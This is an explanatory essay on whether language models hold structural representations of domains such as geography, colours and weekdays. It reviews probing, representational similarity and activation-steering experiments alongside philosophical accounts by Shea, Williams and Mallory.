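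Artiga (2026) explains that philosophers introduced the concept of structural representation to pick out processes that are hard to explain without representations. A rat that plans a route before setting off is a natural candidate, since nothing on the route is present to trigger its cells. Morgan objects that structural representations turn out to be no different from receptors once both notions are spelled out, and that even plants have structural representations.

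### A perfect probe without a map

Suppose three towns lie on a road at kilometres 0, 1 and 5, and a network gives them the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). A linear probe with the weights (0, 1, 5, 0) gives every position correctly. But the vectors are all the same distance apart (about 1.41), whereas the towns are 1, 4 and 5 kilometres apart, so the geography comes from the probe's weights rather than the vectors.

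A fourth town at kilometre 3, with the vector (0, 0, 0, 1), would expose this, because the probe would place it at 0. If a probe also predicts the positions of unseen towns, the vectors do mirror the road along the direction the probe reads. That result doesn't show whether the model uses the differences between vectors or only reads each vector separately.

### Why a match is not enough

The classic objection to structural theories is that matches are too easy to find. If we pair each of three coins with a different town and call two coins "linked" when a road joins their towns, the links mirror the roads perfectly, because we defined them that way. We can do this with any two sets of the same size. The mathematician Max Newman raised an objection of this kind in 1928. The theorem that unrestricted maps let any algorithm match any network that solves the task relies on a similar freedom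 in choosing the map.

Shea's answer, in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, is that a correspondence can help determine content only if the system uses it. Williams divides this requirement into two parts. First, the system's processing must be causally sensitive to the relation among its internal states. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and one could map those differences onto something in the world, but nothing in the brain would respond to the differences. Second, the correspondence must help explain the system's success. Distances among states of a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances among asteroids, but if the asteroids moved and the correspondence was lost, the frog would still catch as many flies.

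Structural theories also need something besides structure to determine which town each dot stands for. Suppose a map's dots are at 0, 1 and 5, and the towns are at 0, 1 and 3. The map could be wrong about the third town, or it could be a perfect map of another road. In a language model, the obvious way to link a vector to a town is through the input, since the model computes the vector when the text names the town. Once that link is fixed, a mismatch counts as misrepresentation, which comes in degrees.

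### Comparing distances, testing transfer, disturbing the structure

Representational similarity analysis, a method borrowed from neuroscience, tests for the correspondence itself. An experimenter computes the distance between every pair of vectors and the distance between the corresponding pair of things, then correlates the two lists of distances. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared the colour-word vectors of BERT and two similar models with a standard space in which distance reflects how different colours look. Williams describes the matches as modest but statistically significant.

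In a second kind of test, researchers teach a model part of a domain and ask it about the rest. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, listed 63 colour names in a prompt, each with its RGB code, the three numbers that give its amounts of red, green and blue. Six were primary and secondary colours, and the others came from one region, such as shades of red. GPT-3 was then given the code of a colour from another region and had to name the colour. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time.

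GPT-3 might have memorised tables of colour codes from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated all the codes about a fixed axis. This gave the names wrong codes but preserved the distances between colours, and accuracy was 36%. They compare the model to someone lost in the woods who, when told that east is north, infers that west is south. When they instead shuffled the codes among the names, which destroyed the structure, accuracy fell to 13%. The largest GPT-2 model scored between 16% and 19% in all three conditions, so only the much larger GPT-3 showed the ability.

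A model could produce the same pattern without knowing how colours relate, by copying whichever name in the prompt had the nearest code. The scoring accepted part of a name, so "blue", which was always in the prompt, counted as correct for "navy blue". Copying would therefore score well on the original and rotated codes and badly on the shuffled ones. Patel and Pavlick report that requiring the exact name lowered the scores but left the trends unchanged, which suggests that copying is not the whole explanation. But the study measured only answers, so it cannot show which internal states, if any, mirror the space of colours.

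The third kind of test changes the internal structure and checks whether behaviour changes to match. Suppose a model places towns A, B and C at 0, 1 and 5 along some direction and correctly answers that B is closer to A than to C. If an experimenter moves C to 1.5, the model should answer that B is closer to C. If she instead adds 10 to all three original positions, the answer should stay the same, because the distances between the towns haven't changed. A model that reads each position separately would probably get this second case wrong, so the two edits together test whether the model uses the relations between positions.

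### Space and time

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could predict the coordinates of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2 and Pythia models, including places and events absent from the probes' training data. But *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reproduces much of this with static embeddings, context-free vectors like fastText's. Static vectors for Wikipedia entries matched Pythia 2.8B on the coordinates of places and Llama 2 7B on people's year of death. Other language models did better, sometimes substantially, but where the paper could examine their advantage, it came mostly from placing people in the right century and places in the right country, rather than from the finer order that a map or timeline would provide.

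So the activations may mirror geography only because they mirror patterns of words that themselves mirror geography. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that the similarity of colours might likewise correlate, though imperfectly, with how colour words occur together. On Williams's account, the correspondence that matters is the one that explains the model's success, and a merely inherited correspondence does not make the activations about places.

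To look for an effect on behaviour, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, trained probes for latitude and longitude on DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, then pushed the activations for a city towards or away from the values that the probe associated with its true coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and pushing them closer helped slightly. The small gain is better evidence than the large loss, which could also come from simply damaging the activations. But moving a city's vector towards its own coordinates could help even a model that never compares two cities.

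### The circle of weekdays

Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and recent experiments give conflicting evidence about what the circle does. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" For each answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32. They fitted a smooth curve through these averages and another through the model's average output probabilities. The table shows how well distances between activations correlated with distances along the output curve.

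| Domain | Activation distance along the curve | Straight-line activation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The correlations in the middle column are weaker evidence than they appear if the curves join the averages in their known order, as they do in a later reconstruction of the weekday circle. Points scattered at random in a space of many dimensions are all about equally far apart. If 26 such points are joined in alphabetical order, every step has about the same length, so the distance along the path from C to F is about three steps. Two unrelated scatters would therefore give a correlation close to 1. The straight-line correlations are not guaranteed to be high in this way, so they are better evidence of structure, even though they are lower.

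Wurgaft and colleagues also replaced the model's activations with points along each path. From Tuesday to Friday, the curve moved the model's answer through Wednesday and Thursday, while the straight line made it jump. Any curve through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday would produce those answers. Two other results are more informative. Between the averages, outputs along the curve were 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs than those along the straight line, on average over the four domains. When they searched for activations that reproduced the natural sequence of outputs, they found paths that resembled the curve more than a straight line (an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays).

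If the circle mirrored continuous time, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should stand for a time between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in the same model. They moved the vector for a weekday around the circle at layer 2 in equal steps. The later activations changed little near each of the seven days and rapidly in between, which suggests seven separate states. In sentences such as "It was 9 am on Monday", the hour moved the vector around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Moving the vector along the circle barely changed the hour that the model predicted for a train's departure, but moving it in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one or two hours, so the model does encode the hour, but outside the circle.

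A model can also have a correspondence that it does not use for a given task. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August. The model arranges months in a circle, so it could answer by rotating from August. Instead it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When they copied the layer 18 state from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

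The key evidence is that the model distinguishes between sums that lead to the same month. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, so they would be the same point on a circle of twelve. But when the experimenters copied states from questions about months into addition problems, the two sums made the model output different numbers. The model stores the sum as positions on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, 3 is at 108 degrees and 15 is at 180. For this task, the model therefore uses a structure that mirrors numbers, and the circle for the answer appears only in later layers.

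### Which relations the model reads

Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, distinguishes the dimensions along which a medium can vary from those to which the system's operations are sensitive. A medium can have dimensions that no operation uses. Suppose a model's vectors encode a town's latitude in one entry and its longitude in another, and later layers read only the first. Distances between the vectors match the map, but the later layers can't distinguish towns on the same latitude.

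For Mallory, structural representation requires computations that act on relations between vehicles. Attention performs such computations, because its score for two positions with vectors h₁ and h₂ is essentially (Qh₁)·(Kh₂), where Q and K are learned matrices, so the score depends on both vectors together. A recurrent network, with its single running state, has no such operation. In a model with attention, the comparison that a given head computes is therefore a better candidate for experimenters to test than ordinary distance. The two may differ, since the matrices can discard some directions and magnify others.

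Not everyone accepts the requirement. In *Structural and Analog Representation*, Maley argues that structural representation is the same as analog representation. A thermometer is the simplest case, because the liquid rises as the temperature does. Mallory replies that the states of such a device can mirror what they represent even if nothing ever compares two of them, and reserves "structural" for cases where something does compare them. Most of the evidence above does not show structural representation in Mallory's sense. Even Williams's best example, an experiment in which adding one fixed vector turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and "China" into "Beijing", does not show that the model itself compares two vectors. Adding the vector also had no effect in 37% of cases.

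### Geography or the statistics of text

Williams argues that reading and writing only text does not prevent a model from representing the world. A model trained only to predict words might first work out the facts and then adjust for the writer, for example when continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography. Or it might rely directly on which words occur together. To test which is true, he proposes adjusting the model's activations, once to match the world more closely and once to match the statistics of text. The adjustment that improves performance more shows which correspondence the model exploits.

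This works only where the two structures differ. They do for Australia, which writers may well mention more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. The static-embedding results suggest that they may also differ in the layout of towns within a country, which word associations capture poorly. But those results also suggest that some models may represent little of that layout, which would leave little to adjust.

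How to measure a model's performance depends on how it was trained. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few writers had noticed. "Warsaw" would still be the most likely next word but would no longer be the right answer. Williams would score a model trained only on prediction by the probability it gives to the text, and one fine-tuned on human ratings by its accuracy. He therefore faults Chen and colleagues for scoring purely predictive models on the facts, and for not comparing their edits with edits towards the statistics of text. His test would be decisive for a particular model and domain, but none of the studies he reviews includes it.

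### What the experimenter supplies

A structural test starts from a description of the domain. Patel and Pavlick described colours by their RGB codes, while Abdou and colleagues used how colours look to people, and the two spaces put different pairs of colours close together. The week can be described as a cycle of seven items or as a continuous stretch of time, and the circle found in Llama matches the cycle much better. A test can also use specific predictions about relations instead of distances. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether the direction for "right" is the negative of the one for "left", and whether the direction for "above and left" is the sum of the directions for "above" and "left".

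The experimenter also chooses the distance measure. If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the straight-line distances between days one, two and three apart are 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95, while the distances along the circle are 0.90, 1.80 and 2.69. Only the distances along the circle are proportional to the number of days. Choosing the measure that fits best makes a match easier to find, which is a milder form of the old objection. Experimenters have much less of this freedom with Othello-GPT, because the rules of the game determine which relations among squares matter.

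Finally, resemblance is symmetrical, but representation is not. A map of Toronto and the city resemble each other, but the city does not represent the map. Yetman notes that mutual information is also symmetrical, and he relies on his other conditions to break the symmetry. For structural resemblance, use breaks it. A driver uses the map to get around the city, and Llama uses its states to answer questions about months, but nothing uses the calendar to navigate Llama's activations.
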